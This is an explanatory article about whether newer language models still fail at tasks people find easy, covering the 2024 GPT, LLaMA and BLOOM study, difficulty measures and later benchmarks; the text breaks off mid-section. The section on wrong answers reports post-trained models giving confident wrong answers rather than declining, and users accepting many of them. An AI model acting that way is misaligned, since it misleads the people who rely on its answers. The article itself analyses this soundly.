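# Do larger and newer AI models stop failing at tasks people find easy?

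## What does it mean for a model's errors to match what people find hard?

When large language models make mistakes, it is often on tasks a person would get right. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) describes models that could add numbers of fifty digits or more but failed at "Add 3913 and 92". Most adults would get 4005 with a pencil. Changing the request to "3913 + 92 =" could be enough to get the right answer.

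Those models date from 2023 or earlier. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compares a later model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with people. On AIME 2025, a competition paper for strong school mathematicians, the model scored 13.2 out of 15, against a human average of 6.24. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids, it scored 41%, against a human average of 64.2%. Newer models do well on these puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 98.5%, according to results that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). He complains that Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what its user wanted. He bases this on his own and other users' impressions, and the problem would be hard to measure.

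Anyone who gives work to a model has to decide how much of it to check. If a human colleague can do the hard part of a job, you can usually trust her with the easy part, because one skill in a person often predicts similar skills. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in *Jagged Intelligence* (2026) that this does not hold for AI. Yet developers mostly advertise scores on hard problems. In *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and told customers that they could delegate tasks with greater confidence in the model's judgement. Whether that score justifies leaving a spreadsheet unchecked depends on how the model's errors are spread over easy and hard work. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic analysis of why people adopt such tools, treats this as a problem of discoverability, since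 a system can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if its users cannot find out where it is reliable.

The observation is older than language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that machines needed relatively little computation for high-level reasoning, which people find hard, and a great deal for perception, which people manage without effort. This is now called Moravec's paradox. Morris and colleagues trace the word "jagged" to a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, and The Indian Express, in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, credits the phrase "jagged intelligence" to Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers. Karpathy wrote in 2024 that some things work extremely well by human standards while others fail catastrophically, and that "it's not always obvious which is which".

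Success on a hard task and failure on an easy one are evidence of a mismatch only if the same model produced both results, and popular examples often leave this unclear. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*, a summary of Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, mentions a version of Google's Gemini that earned 35 of 42 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and a clock-reading test on which the best model was right 50.1% of the time and people 90.1%. It doesn't show that the olympiad model was the one misreading clocks. Karpathy himself made a similar objection in April 2026, in remarks reported in The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*. He said that many of the silly mistakes come from free or outdated products and many of the feats from the newest paid ones.

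### Scaling, post-training and the success curve

Developers improve language models in two broad ways, scaling and post-training. Scaling means training with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), more data or more computation. Post-training is everything after the initial text-prediction stage. It includes instruction tuning, where the model learns from examples of requests and good responses, and reinforcement learning, where the model's attempts are scored and it is adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Post-training also produces reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. A new commercial model usually differs from its predecessor in several of these ways, so comparing generations can show that the pattern of errors changed without showing which difference caused the change.

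A model's success curve shows the share of tasks it gets right at each level of difficulty, from the easiest for people to the hardest. If the curve were a perfect step, the model would succeed at every task below some difficulty and fail at every task above it. A user who knew that threshold could delegate every task below it without checking the results.

Real curves are less tidy, even for people. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) gave 496 people 23 mazes of graded difficulty, and about 13% of them did worse on the easier mazes than on the harder ones. The paper also compares how well 48 people and 12 computer programs continue or complete letter series. Two of the programs looked for arithmetic progressions in the alphabet. They scored well overall and solved some difficult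 series of this type, but they missed simple series that followed a different rule, and their success was less step-like than that of most of the human participants. On another test in the paper, which used simple learning environments, the machines' success was more step-like than the people's. The human baseline is therefore noisy, and machines can be either more or less step-like than people.

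### How hard is a task for people?

Any version of this question requires a measure of how hard people find each task, to compare with the model's errors. Researchers have used people's difficulty ratings, how often people fail and how long they take, and these measures can rank the same tasks differently.

Zhou and colleagues asked people how likely a person would be to fail at various questions, then fitted the answers to countable features such as the number of carried digits in a sum. The resulting scale runs from 0 to 100 and gives the expected percentage of failures. Ratings are useful here because a user choosing what to delegate has only an impression of difficulty to go on, but that impression can be wrong. Unscrambling "efe" into an English word is rated 18 and adding 24427 to 7120 is rated 35, so people apparently expect more than a third of others to get the sum wrong. The raters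 were also mostly non-experts, and many specialist questions are rated near 100. Because nearly everybody is expected to fail those questions, the ratings can't distinguish a hard chemistry question from a much harder one.

Researchers can measure how hard a task is for people without guesswork by giving it to them and counting how many fail. But the failure rate depends on who takes the test. A puzzle that half the contestants at a linguistics olympiad get wrong would defeat far more than half of the general public. Existing human data are scarcest for easy tasks, where model failures look strange, because test designers remove questions that everybody answers correctly. As Hernández-Orallo and colleagues explain, such questions don't help distinguish one person from another. Collecting new data is also slow, since even if 300 people all answer a question correctly, that only shows that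 the failure rate is probably below 1%.

The time people take is a useful measure of difficulty for long tasks, such as fixing a program, where few people will attempt the same task and a failure rate is hard to obtain. But time also depends on the amount of work. Copying out 500 addresses takes an afternoon and no thought, while a riddle may take ten seconds or never be solved. Time also varies with the person's skill, and an average over those who finished leaves out everyone who gave up. It hardly separates easy tasks, since recognising a cup, noticing that a sentence is a joke and adding two small numbers all take a moment, though Moravec's point was that such tasks can differ greatly in difficulty for a machine.

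Text features such as length and rare words, which could be used to avoid all three problems, may be poor measures of what people find hard. Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage (2026), in *Four Quadrants of Difficulty*, tested such features on a collection of sentence pairs, where the task is to say whether one sentence follows from the other. The features had almost no correlation with how much human annotators disagreed, or with how hard the pairs were for three small language models (BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2) to learn. All the features together explained less than 5% of the variation in human disagreement. The models did tend to have more trouble with pairs that people disagreed about. The study used one dataset and old models, and disagreement may reflect an ambiguous question more than a hard one. Still, the result is a reason to distrust any difficulty scale that nobody has checked against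 people doing the task in question.

### Four quantities

"The errors match what people find hard" can mean at least four things.

In the simplest sense, it means that the model rarely fails at tasks nearly everyone would get right. The share of these tasks it fails is its easy-task error rate, which ignores hard tasks. This is probably the most important number for routine work, although it is sensitive to where the researcher draws the line for "nearly everyone" and to mistakes in the answer key. If 2% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model will appear to fail on 2% of easy tasks.

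Difficulty concordance measures how closely a model's whole success curve, plotted against human difficulty, resembles a step. A weak model can be highly concordant if it does all the very easy tasks and nothing else, while a strong model can have low concordance if its few failures are scattered evenly over the range of difficulty.

Difficulty agreement is the correlation between two rankings of the same items, one by how hard people find them and one by how hard models find them. It runs from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical). *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.57 for problems from the International Linguistics Olympiad, measuring difficulty by the share of contestants, or of models, that met each criterion in the official marking schemes. That is a clear relationship, but it leaves a lot of room for exceptions. For example, the problem on Komnzo seemed easier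 for the models, and the one on Iquito seemed easier for the human contestants. Agreement can be perfect even when concordance is poor. If a model solves 99% of the easiest items, 98% of the middling ones and 97% of the hardest, its order matches the human one exactly, but its success rate barely falls as the items get harder.

The expectation gap is the difference between where people predict a model will succeed and where it does. It depends on the users as much as on the model, and it can shrink because users have learned what to expect from the model. It can also be tiny for a useless model. Zhou and colleagues recall that early language models failed at sums as simple as 20 + 183, but this caused little trouble because everyone could see that the models were bad at addition and nobody used them for it.

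Jaggedness, as Morris and colleagues define it, is a different measure because it compares a model's performance across subjects, not across levels of difficulty within a subject. They express each test score as a number of standard deviations above or below the human average, then take the standard deviation of those numbers across tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 in mathematics and −1.02 on the grid puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47, and the index fell to 0.91.

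They offer this as an illustration of the method, and with only two tests it should be treated as no more than that. The first model already had close to full marks in mathematics, so nearly all the room for improvement was in the puzzles, and almost any better model would have looked smoother. Even a model with full marks on both tests would score about 0.47 on the index, not zero, because full marks are further above the human average on one test than on the other.

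### Putting a number on concordance

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues supply the usual measure of concordance, which they call generality. Write ψ(h) for the model's success rate on tasks of difficulty h. The calculation has four steps:

- Capability, Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh, is the area under the success curve.
- The moment, M = ∫ h·ψ(h) dh, gives more weight to successes on harder tasks.
- Spread, S = √(2M − Ψ²), grows as success spills away from a clean step.
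- Generality, Γ = 1/S, is the reciprocal of spread.

If a model succeeds at every task below difficulty c and fails at every task above it, then Ψ = c and M = c²/2, so its spread is zero and its generality is infinite. If capability stays the same, moving successes from harder tasks to easier ones always raises generality.

If a model's success curve never rises as tasks get harder, we can picture the model as having a breaking point that shifts at random from task to task. The model succeeds whenever a task's difficulty is below the breaking point for that task. Capability is the average breaking point, and spread is the standard deviation. High generality means that the breaking point hardly moves, so a user who knows how difficult a task is can largely predict whether the model will succeed.

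For a smooth S-shaped (logistic) curve, generality measures steepness. If the curve is ψ(h) = 1/(1 + e^((h−m)/s)) and starts near 100%, its steepest slope is 1/(4s) and its spread is πs/√3, so generality is about 2.2 times the maximum slope. Zhou and colleagues, who use generality to measure difficulty concordance, describe the two as equal. Under the 2021 formulas they are proportional, but this doesn't affect which of two models ranks higher. The choice of scale matters more, because generality depends on the units of difficulty and two values are comparable only if they come from the same scale.

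### A worked example

In an invented example, a test has 100 easy, 100 medium and 100 hard tasks, as rated by people. An older model gets 10% of the easy tasks wrong, 50% of the medium and 95% of the hard. A newer model gets 5%, 10% and 20% wrong. The newer model is better at every level of difficulty, and its overall success rate is 88%, up from 48%. Do its errors also match human difficulty more closely?

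| Quantity | Older model | Newer model | Did the gap close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-task error rate | 10% | 5% | Yes, it halved |
| Easy errors as a share of all errors | 6.5% (10 of 155) | 14.3% (5 of 35) | No, it widened |
| Fall in success from easy to hard | 85 points | 15 points | No, the curve is much flatter |
| Generality (each band one unit wide) | 1.35 | 1.26 | No, slightly less concordant |
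| Difficulty agreement across the bands | 1 | 1 | No change |
| Expectation gap | needs users' predictions | needs users' predictions | Cannot be computed |

The number of errors on easy tasks halves, but their share of all errors more than doubles because errors on hard tasks fall faster. Someone who collects the newer model's mistakes will find a larger proportion of embarrassing ones and may wrongly conclude that it has got worse at easy tasks. The flatter curve is a real change, though. With the older model, a user who knew that a task was hard could be almost sure the answer was wrong, since 95% of those answers were. With the newer model, knowing that a task is hard is much less useful for predicting whether the answer is wrong.

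Generality falls only slightly, from 1.35 to 1.26, because the test doesn't include hard enough tasks. The formula counts success beyond the hardest band as zero, so the newer model's curve appears to drop from 80% to zero at the edge, rather like a step. If we add a fourth band of still harder tasks, where the newer model solves 40% and the older none, the newer model's generality falls to 0.93 while the older model's doesn't change. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recommend a range of difficulty wide enough for every system to score full marks at one end and fail completely at the other. For strong models, that range must include very hard tasks, even if the study is mainly about easy ones.

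The expectation gap also depends on what users believe. Suppose they had learned the older model's success rates from long experience, so their gap was zero. They then see the newer model solve 80% of the hard tasks and decide that anything easier must be safe, which overestimates its success rate by 5 points on easy tasks and 10 on medium ones. With the older model, they checked every medium and hard answer and missed 10 errors among the easy ones. If they keep that habit with the newer model, they miss 5. If they check only the hard answers, they do half as much checking but miss 15.

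## What did the 2024 study of GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models find?

In 2022 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said of the mismatch between what models and people find hard that "maybe over time that discrepancy will diminish". Two years later Zhou and colleagues tested whether it had in a study published in *Nature*. According to *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a press release about the study from Universitat Politècnica de València, it had not. The results are more mixed. Newer and larger models got more questions right, including some that people find very hard. But they still missed easy ones, and they gave wrong answers to many questions that older models hadn't answered at all. Most of the evidence concerns how closely models' success tracks the difficulty of questions for people, and how often models avoid answering. The evidence on how often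 models fail at easy tasks is weaker, because some of the easiest questions in the study weren't very easy for people.

### Models, questions and scoring

The study covers 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. Ten are OpenAI's GPT models, from a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters to two versions of GPT-4. Ten belong to Meta's LLaMA series and twelve to BLOOM, which the scientific collaboration BigScience developed openly. Seventeen are base models, trained only to continue a text, and the other fifteen have also had post-training.

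OpenAI changed several things between successive GPT models, so the GPT results show how the product line developed but not what caused the changes. LLaMA and BLOOM allow a cleaner comparison, because nine of their base models (three LLaMA and six BLOOM) have a post-trained version of the same size. The largest BLOOM pair isn't quite matched, because the researchers had to store the post-trained model's parameters less precisely to fit it on their hardware. This can slightly reduce accuracy.

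Each model answered questions of five types:

| Type | Questions | What the model has to do | Measure of human difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | Add two numbers of 1 to 100 digits | Number of carried digits |
| Anagrams | 1,570 | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters |
| Cities | 2,341 | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | How little known the city is |
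| Science | About 1,540 | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic science to graduate level | People's judgements of difficulty |
| Text transformations | 730 | Edit or reformat a text, such as a conference agenda | Length of the texts and number of edits between them |

The researchers asked every question in 15 wordings, which they took or adapted from sources such as textbooks, exams and the internet. This produced about 4.2 million responses, too many to mark by hand, so they wrote simple matching rules to sort them into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant responses include "I don't know", refusals on ethical grounds, and any other text that isn't an answer. For example, a base model may continue a sum with three more sums.

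The survey behind the 0-to-100 difficulty scale was the first of the paper's two human studies. For most types of question, the researchers compared several features and kept the one that best matched how hard people expected the questions to be. They then ranked the questions of each type and split them into 30 groups of equal size. A model's success curve shows the share of correct responses in each group, averaged over the 15 wordings.

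### Success on easy and hard questions

All the models answered fewer questions correctly as the questions got harder for people, and the rank correlation was high in every case except BLOOM on addition. A user's sense of what is hard is therefore a useful guide to where a model is likelier to fail. But a high correlation doesn't mean a model is dependable on easy questions.

No LLaMA model got 60% of the simplest questions right, after a deduction for lucky guesses in the science test. The GPT models did better, but they also failed at some very simple questions, most clearly in anagrams, questions about cities, and text transformations. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5-turbo, mainly at medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy questions. Zhou and colleagues conclude that users cannot rely on the latest models of any of the three families in any range of difficulty.

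The paper opens with a failed sum, 3913 plus 92, but addition isn't on its list of the easy tasks that the GPT models failed most clearly. Moros-Daval, one of the co-authors, uses the sum again in a 2025 summary, *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?*. The example shows that such failures happened, but it is a poor guide to which easy tasks gave these models the most trouble.

In science, GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty, the only exception Zhou and colleagues mention. Scaling and post-training therefore seem to have come close to producing a dependable easy range on one of the five types of question. But a thousand of the science questions came from OpenBookQA, a collection that had been public since 2018, so GPT-4 may have seen some of them in training, which could explain the result. Josep Curto of the Open University of Catalonia points to this general problem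 with published tests in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), a set of reactions from outside experts.

In the study's press release, Moros-Daval says there is no "safe zone" because the models aren't 100% accurate even on simple tasks. But even a perfect model might have scored below 100% in this study, because the researchers limited the length of responses and estimate that the limits left enough room for the answer in about 99% of cases. The gap between GPT-4's almost perfect science score and 100% may therefore mean little. The length limits can't explain LLaMA's scores below 60%, or the GPT models' obvious failures on easy anagrams.

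The paper's summary measure of difficulty concordance is the generality formula, rescaled to 0 to 100 and averaged over the five question types. Post-trained models score lower on it than base models. Among the post-trained models, the most powerful in each family succeeds most often and is the least sensitive to wording, but it is no more concordant than weaker ones.

Concordance can fall while a model makes fewer errors at every level of difficulty, as in the worked example earlier, so these scores alone do not establish a decline. The evidence against GPT-4 is that its errors on easy tasks did not clearly decrease, which is visible only in the success curves. Zhou and colleagues recommend against using the summary scores without a detailed breakdown.

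### Wrong answers in place of no answer

The GPT models changed most clearly in how they failed. The smallest GPT-3 model often gave no usable answer. Non-answers fell steeply between that model and text-davinci-003, a post-trained model from 2022, and wrong answers increasingly replaced them. Non-answers rose slightly with GPT-3.5-turbo and almost disappeared with GPT-4. The LLaMA models changed in the same direction, though less. "They are answering almost everything these days," José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, told *Nature*'s news service, as quoted in Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all*.

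To separate the effect of scaling from that of post-training, Zhou and colleagues plotted the results for LLaMA, BLOOM and the GPT base models against the computation used in training. Post-trained models avoided answering much less often than base models and gave many more wrong answers. As base models got larger, they gave more correct answers but also considerably more wrong ones, because they answered more often. Wrong answers did not decrease with scale in the post-trained models either.

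Whether this makes a model less reliable depends on how one counts. Suppose that a base model and a post-trained model each respond to 100 questions, with these invented results:

| | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 | 50 |
| Avoidant | 70 | 5 |
| Incorrect | 20 | 45 |
| Correct or avoidant, as a share of all responses | 80% | 55% |
| Incorrect, as a share of all failures | 22% | 90% |
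| Incorrect, as a share of all answers given | 67% | 47% |

Zhou and colleagues report the share of responses that are correct or avoidant, which they call prudence, and the share of failures that are wrong answers. The post-trained model does worse on both measures. But if we exclude non-answers, two thirds of the base model's answers are wrong, compared with fewer than half of the post-trained model's. The paper's title, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, is true if reliability means prudence, but would be false in this example if it meant the chance that an answer is right.

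Prudence matters because a user may act on a plausible wrong answer, while nonsense only wastes a few seconds. "Prudence" overstates what the base models did, though, because much of their avoidance was text that didn't respond to the question, not recognition of their limits. When post-trained models avoided a question, they more often said that they didn't know, which is more useful. Zhou and colleagues call this a positive trend, but they found it inconsistent and too small to make up for the overall fall in avoidance.

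Harder questions seldom made the models more likely to decline to answer. The last three GPT models showed a weak tendency to do so on anagrams, cities and science, as did a few LLaMA models on anagrams and science. In some other cases, the models declined more often at first, but the rate then levelled off as the questions continued to get harder. Users therefore could not rely on a model to decline tasks it was unable to do.

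The researchers suspect that developers' choices are partly to blame, since post-training has usually penalised answers that hedge. They suggest training models for difficulty concordance instead, using larger collections of human judgements. Moros-Daval is working on another remedy, estimating the model's confidence and replacing any answer below a threshold, such as 80%, with "I don't know". She wants to judge such rules by which questions the model declines as well as by overall accuracy, because a model that often declines trivial questions would be of little use.

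### Can people spot the wrong answers?

A wrong answer does less harm if the user notices it. In their second human study, Zhou and colleagues showed people the models' responses and asked them to say whether each was correct, incorrect or avoidant, or that they were unsure. The researchers considered an area safe if people rarely accepted wrong answers as correct, and they found very few such areas. According to Engadget's summary of *Nature*'s own news report, people typically accepted between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers.

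If a model gets 5% of easy questions wrong and its users accept 10% to 40% of those errors as correct, between 0.5% and 2% of all its answers to easy questions are wrong and go unnoticed. That may be fine for quiz questions but unacceptable for drug doses.

People were good at spotting errors in easy additions and in a wider range of anagrams, both of which are quick to check. If a model unscrambles "ngiotuq" as "quoting", anyone can compare the letters, even if they couldn't have solved the anagram themselves. But someone who has never heard of Akil can't tell just by looking at an answer whether it correctly names the largest city within 39 km of Akil. Easy addition seems to be an area, or nearly one, where either the model makes no errors or people can spot them. Zhou and colleagues don't mention these exceptions in their abstract, where they write that the newer models have no such easy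 areas.

Participants could recognise hard questions, on which the models fail most, but they still often accepted wrong answers to them. The researchers interpret this as over-reliance. Lack of knowledge may partly explain it, since the participants were mostly non-experts and a chemist would probably catch more errors in a chemistry answer. Still, the result is worrying for the many people who use language models for subjects they know little about.

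### The same question in other words

Post-training made the models less sensitive to how a question was worded. The GPT base models and all the LLaMA models were highly sensitive to wording, even for addition, where the request is unambiguous. GPT-3 davinci, the largest of the GPT-3 base models, could answer some easy questions only with certain wordings. The post-trained GPT models changed their answers much less when the wording changed. The LLaMA chat models also improved on their base versions, but by less.

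Each point on the success curves is an average over 15 wordings, so a score of 80% on easy questions could mean that the model always misses a fifth of them, or that it answers them all correctly except when they are put in three of the wordings. In the second case, users could avoid the failures by learning which wordings to avoid. The researchers therefore checked each wording separately for a safe range that the average hid. They still found pockets of variability at all levels of difficulty, even in the post-trained models.

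Some wordings also worked better for hard questions and worse for easy ones. Someone who picks the wording that works best on a difficult problem and then uses it for everything could get more errors on easy questions, where they would have little reason to look for them. The 15 wordings were meant to be natural, but the researchers had no data on how often people use each one, so the averages may not match what a typical user would have seen in 2023.

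### How easy were the easy questions?

The study's low-difficulty groups contain the easiest questions of each type, which aren't always questions that nearly everyone would get right. The clearest case is the questions about cities, where the paper prints three examples rated 91.66, 92.64 and 99.87 out of 100 for difficulty. The lowest-rated asks for the largest city within 27 km of Toronto, and people expected more than nine in ten others to get it wrong. That question is hard even though Toronto is very well known, so there were probably few city questions that most people could answer. A model that misses the easiest city questions is weak at geography, but it isn't failing at something people find easy.

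The addition questions at the low end of the scale were easy, but their difficulty ratings were too high. In a plot of simple arithmetic results in Moros-Daval's summary, the difficulty scale begins at 22.8, even for the simplest sums. Errors on short anagrams and simple sums are therefore much better evidence of a mismatch than errors on questions about cities. An average over all five types of question, like the one in the summary scores, combines the stronger evidence with the weaker.

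Andreas Kaltenbrunner, also of the Open University of Catalonia, criticises the choice of tasks on other grounds. In Science Media Centre Spain's collection, he argues that anagrams, additions and geographical questions are particularly hard for language models, and that few people use the models for them. The first point is hardly an objection, because the researchers were looking for tasks that are easy for people and hard for models. The second point is fairer. The GPT and LLaMA models also failed at easy examples of text transformations, which are closer to office work, but the study had only 730 of these questions, spread over 73 tasks.

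The models also worked under conditions most people would find awkward. None of them could use a calculator or had been trained to reason at length. On anagrams and basic science questions, the standard limit was 72 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), although GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 were allowed up to 1,000. The paper's example prompts for text transformation include an instruction to give only the result. A person adding two long numbers writes down the carried digits, but a model that has to answer immediately can't do the equivalent. These conditions were a fair match for how people used chatbots in early 2023, but they make the results a poor guide to what the same models could have done with fewer restrictions. Zhou and colleagues say that models with tools or more sophisticated reasoning may behave differently.

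### Newer models

The journal received the paper in June 2023 and published it 15 months later. By then OpenAI had released GPT-4o and a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, and Meta had released Llama 3. Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid told Science Media Centre Spain that the conclusions probably extend to GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are technically similar to their predecessors, but not necessarily to o1. He had tried the paper's example questions on o1-preview by hand and reported a significant improvement on those that GPT-4 had failed, though he gave no numbers.

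Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues also tried newer models. In a document of examples that accompanies the paper, o1-preview correctly unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 also missed "yummy". The document shows o1-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet similarly solving hard questions on science, cities and text transformations but failing easy ones. It also shows failures on questions from the hardest 1%. On many of these, o1-mini and o1-preview spent between 50 and more than 140 seconds before giving a wrong answer, when they could have declined to answer.

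These examples show that the newer models could still fail in this way, but not how often they did. A model that missed only 1% of the study's 1,570 anagrams would still produce about 16 failures, so a striking one would be easy to find. The researchers call the examples anecdotal, but the press release presents the continued problems in o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a further finding, without mentioning that they rest on selected cases. Haya's informal test is also compatible with the "myyum" failure, since a model can make far fewer easy errors than GPT-4 and still make some.

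In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers tested 15 models, including o1, on 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. These questions differ from those in the 2024 study, so the results can't show whether the 2024 success curves have changed. The researchers also replaced the single scale of difficulty with 18 scales, which rate, for example, how much logical reasoning, knowledge of a field, or understanding of other people's beliefs a question requires. They rate each model's abilities on the same scales, and a model will probably fail a question that requires more ability than it has on even one of them.

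This suggests another explanation for the failures on easy questions. A question can be easy for people overall and still require the one thing a model is bad at. The failures would then look random on a scale of human difficulty but follow a pattern on the more detailed scales. Some evidence supports this. The 18 ratings, combined with a rating of how easily a question can be guessed, predicted success on individual questions better than the alternative methods in the paper, especially on new kinds of task. Ordinary users don't have these ratings, so the failures would still surprise them.

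One of the scales, volume, also casts doubt on how the 2024 study measured difficulty. It covers questions that are harder only because there is more to do. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of ten simple additions that count as correct only if all ten are right. Each addition is easy, but doing ten gives more chances to make a mistake. The same is largely true of a sum with 60 carried digits, or a text transformation that scores as difficult because the text is long. When GPT-4 added very long numbers correctly, it may have shown an ability to repeat easy steps without a mistake more than an ability to do harder arithmetic. If so, its success on "hard" sums gave users even less reason to expect it to get every short one right.

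## Do newer models gain more on hard tasks than on easy ones?

Among strong models, newer ones have usually gained more percentage points on hard tasks than on easy ones, largely because older models already did most of the easy tasks and left little room for improvement. Newer models often remove a larger share of the errors on easier tasks, however. These findings come from studies that split one set of tasks by difficulty and give the whole set to weaker and stronger models, so they mainly show how success rates vary with difficulty. They are weaker evidence of how often models fail at easy tasks, because few of these sets include a group of tasks that nearly everyone would get right.

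### Why the unit matters

A model that gets 95% of easy tasks and 20% of hard tasks right can gain at most 5 points on the easy tasks but up to 80 on the hard ones. We can avoid this limit by measuring the fraction of errors that disappeared, or by comparing the odds of success, which are successes divided by failures. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4, and 90% means odds of 9.

These units can disagree about the same results. Masud, Alam and Islam (2026), in *BANGLAPLAN*, gave planning problems to Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, with its reasoning switched off and then on. This is how often it produced the right plan:

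| | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Success without reasoning | 37.2% | 7.4% |
| Success with reasoning | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Gain in percentage points | 54.4 | 52.2 |
| Share of errors removed | 87% | 56% |
| Success rate multiplied by | 2.5 | 8.1 |
| Odds of success multiplied by | 18.4 | 18.5 |

Whether reasoning helped more on easy or hard problems depends on the measure. Easy problems gained slightly more in percentage points and had a much larger share of their errors removed. The success rate grew by a far larger factor on hard problems, while the odds of success grew by about the same factor on both. Someone who has to find and correct the bad plans will care most about the share of errors removed, and someone who wants to know how many more problems get solved will care about percentage points.

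Odds are useful for checking whether an AI model has improved evenly across easy and hard tasks. In the Rasch model, a simple and widely used statistical model of test results, the logarithm of the odds of success equals the test-taker's ability minus the question's difficulty. A rise in ability therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor on every question. If the odds grow by the same factor on easy and hard tasks, a general rise in ability is enough to explain the results.

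Multiplying the odds of success by the same factor on every task produces uneven gains in percentage points. If the odds quadruple, a success rate of 5% rises to 17%, 50% rises to 80%, and 95% rises to 98.7%. The gain in points is largest on tasks the model was getting right about half the time. Those are easy tasks for a weak model and hard tasks for a strong one, so the gains seem to move towards harder tasks as models improve, even if the pattern of their abilities hasn't changed.

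### Word puzzles that people solved or missed

The best way to grade tasks by difficulty is to see how people do on them. *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) uses puzzles that each give three clues to one Dutch word. For example, a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a profession all lead to *advocaat*. Three native speakers tried each of the 200 test puzzles, and 54% of their answers were right. The table groups the puzzles by how many of the three people solved them, and compares OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from April 2025 with GPT-5.6 Sol from July 2026 on its highest reasoning setting. The last three columns are calculated from the published scores.

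| People who solved it | Puzzles | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gain in points | Errors removed | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 31.4% | 72.5% | 41.1 | 60% | 5.8 |
| One | 47 | 50.0% | 90.4% | 40.4 | 81% | 9.4 |
| Two | 53 | 68.6% | 93.4% | 24.8 | 79% | 6.5 |
| All three | 57 | 78.9% | 95.3% | 16.4 | 78% | 5.4 |

Measured in percentage points, accuracy rose two and a half times as much on the puzzles that everyone missed as on those that everyone solved. But the newer model removed the smallest share of errors on the puzzles that everyone missed. The odds of a correct answer grew by nearly the same factor in these two groups, and by more in the groups between them. With about 50 puzzles in each group, the differences in odds could easily be noise. There is no sign here that easy puzzles were neglected, since the newer model removed more than three quarters of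 the errors on them.

Reasoning produced a large part of the gain. With reasoning switched off, Sol solved 46.5% of the puzzles that everyone missed and 87.4% of those that everyone solved. Switching it on raised those rates by 26.0 and 7.9 percentage points, and roughly tripled the odds of a correct solution in both groups.

A newer model can still do worse on easy puzzles. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna, the weaker of the study's two GPT-5.6 models, scored 72.2% on the puzzles that all three people solved, below GPT-4.1's 78.9%. On the puzzles that nobody solved, Luna scored 34.9%, slightly above GPT-4.1. The first difference is about four puzzles and the second is one or two, so this is weak evidence of a trade-off between easy and hard puzzles. With reasoning on its highest setting, Luna beat GPT-4.1 in every group.

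Weaker models, by contrast, gained more percentage points on easy puzzles than on hard ones. Google's Gemma 3 comes in several sizes, which makes it a fairer test of scaling than a comparison between OpenAI's generations. Between the versions with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters, success rose from 5.0% to 21.3% on the puzzles that nobody solved and from 23.7% to 55.8% on those that everybody solved, so the gain was about twice as large on the easy puzzles. The odds of success grew about fivefold on the hardest group and fourfold on the easiest, which is again close to an even improvement. We should expect this pattern if the gain in points depends mostly on the model's initial success rate.

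Sol still got 4.7% of its answers wrong on the puzzles that all three people solved, or about 16 of 342 answers, counting six different clue orders for each puzzle. This isn't a reliable error rate for easy tasks, because the group probably includes puzzles that many people would miss. If 70% of people can solve a puzzle, there is a 34% chance that three people picked at random will all solve it.

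The clues also come from Dutch Wikipedia pages that list the meanings of a word. When van Noord and Voors ran a simple keyword search over the text of 2,087 such pages, it found the right word for 69% of the puzzles. A model that can recall these pages has an advantage over the human solvers, which might explain some of its success on puzzles that none of the three people solved. This advantage can't be the whole explanation, because the open-weight models in the study were probably trained on Wikipedia too, and they all scored below 40%.

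### Programming problems

Some of the extra gain on hard tasks might be real, even if most of it comes from scores on easy tasks having no room to rise. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for a real extra gain in results from LiveCodeBench, a collection of 1,055 programming-contest problems. People had labelled the problems easy, medium or hard without using any model's results. The 66 models in the analysis wrote their programs directly from the problem statement, without tools. Newer models usually come with better tools, so if tools were allowed, it would be unclear whether the models or the tools had improved.

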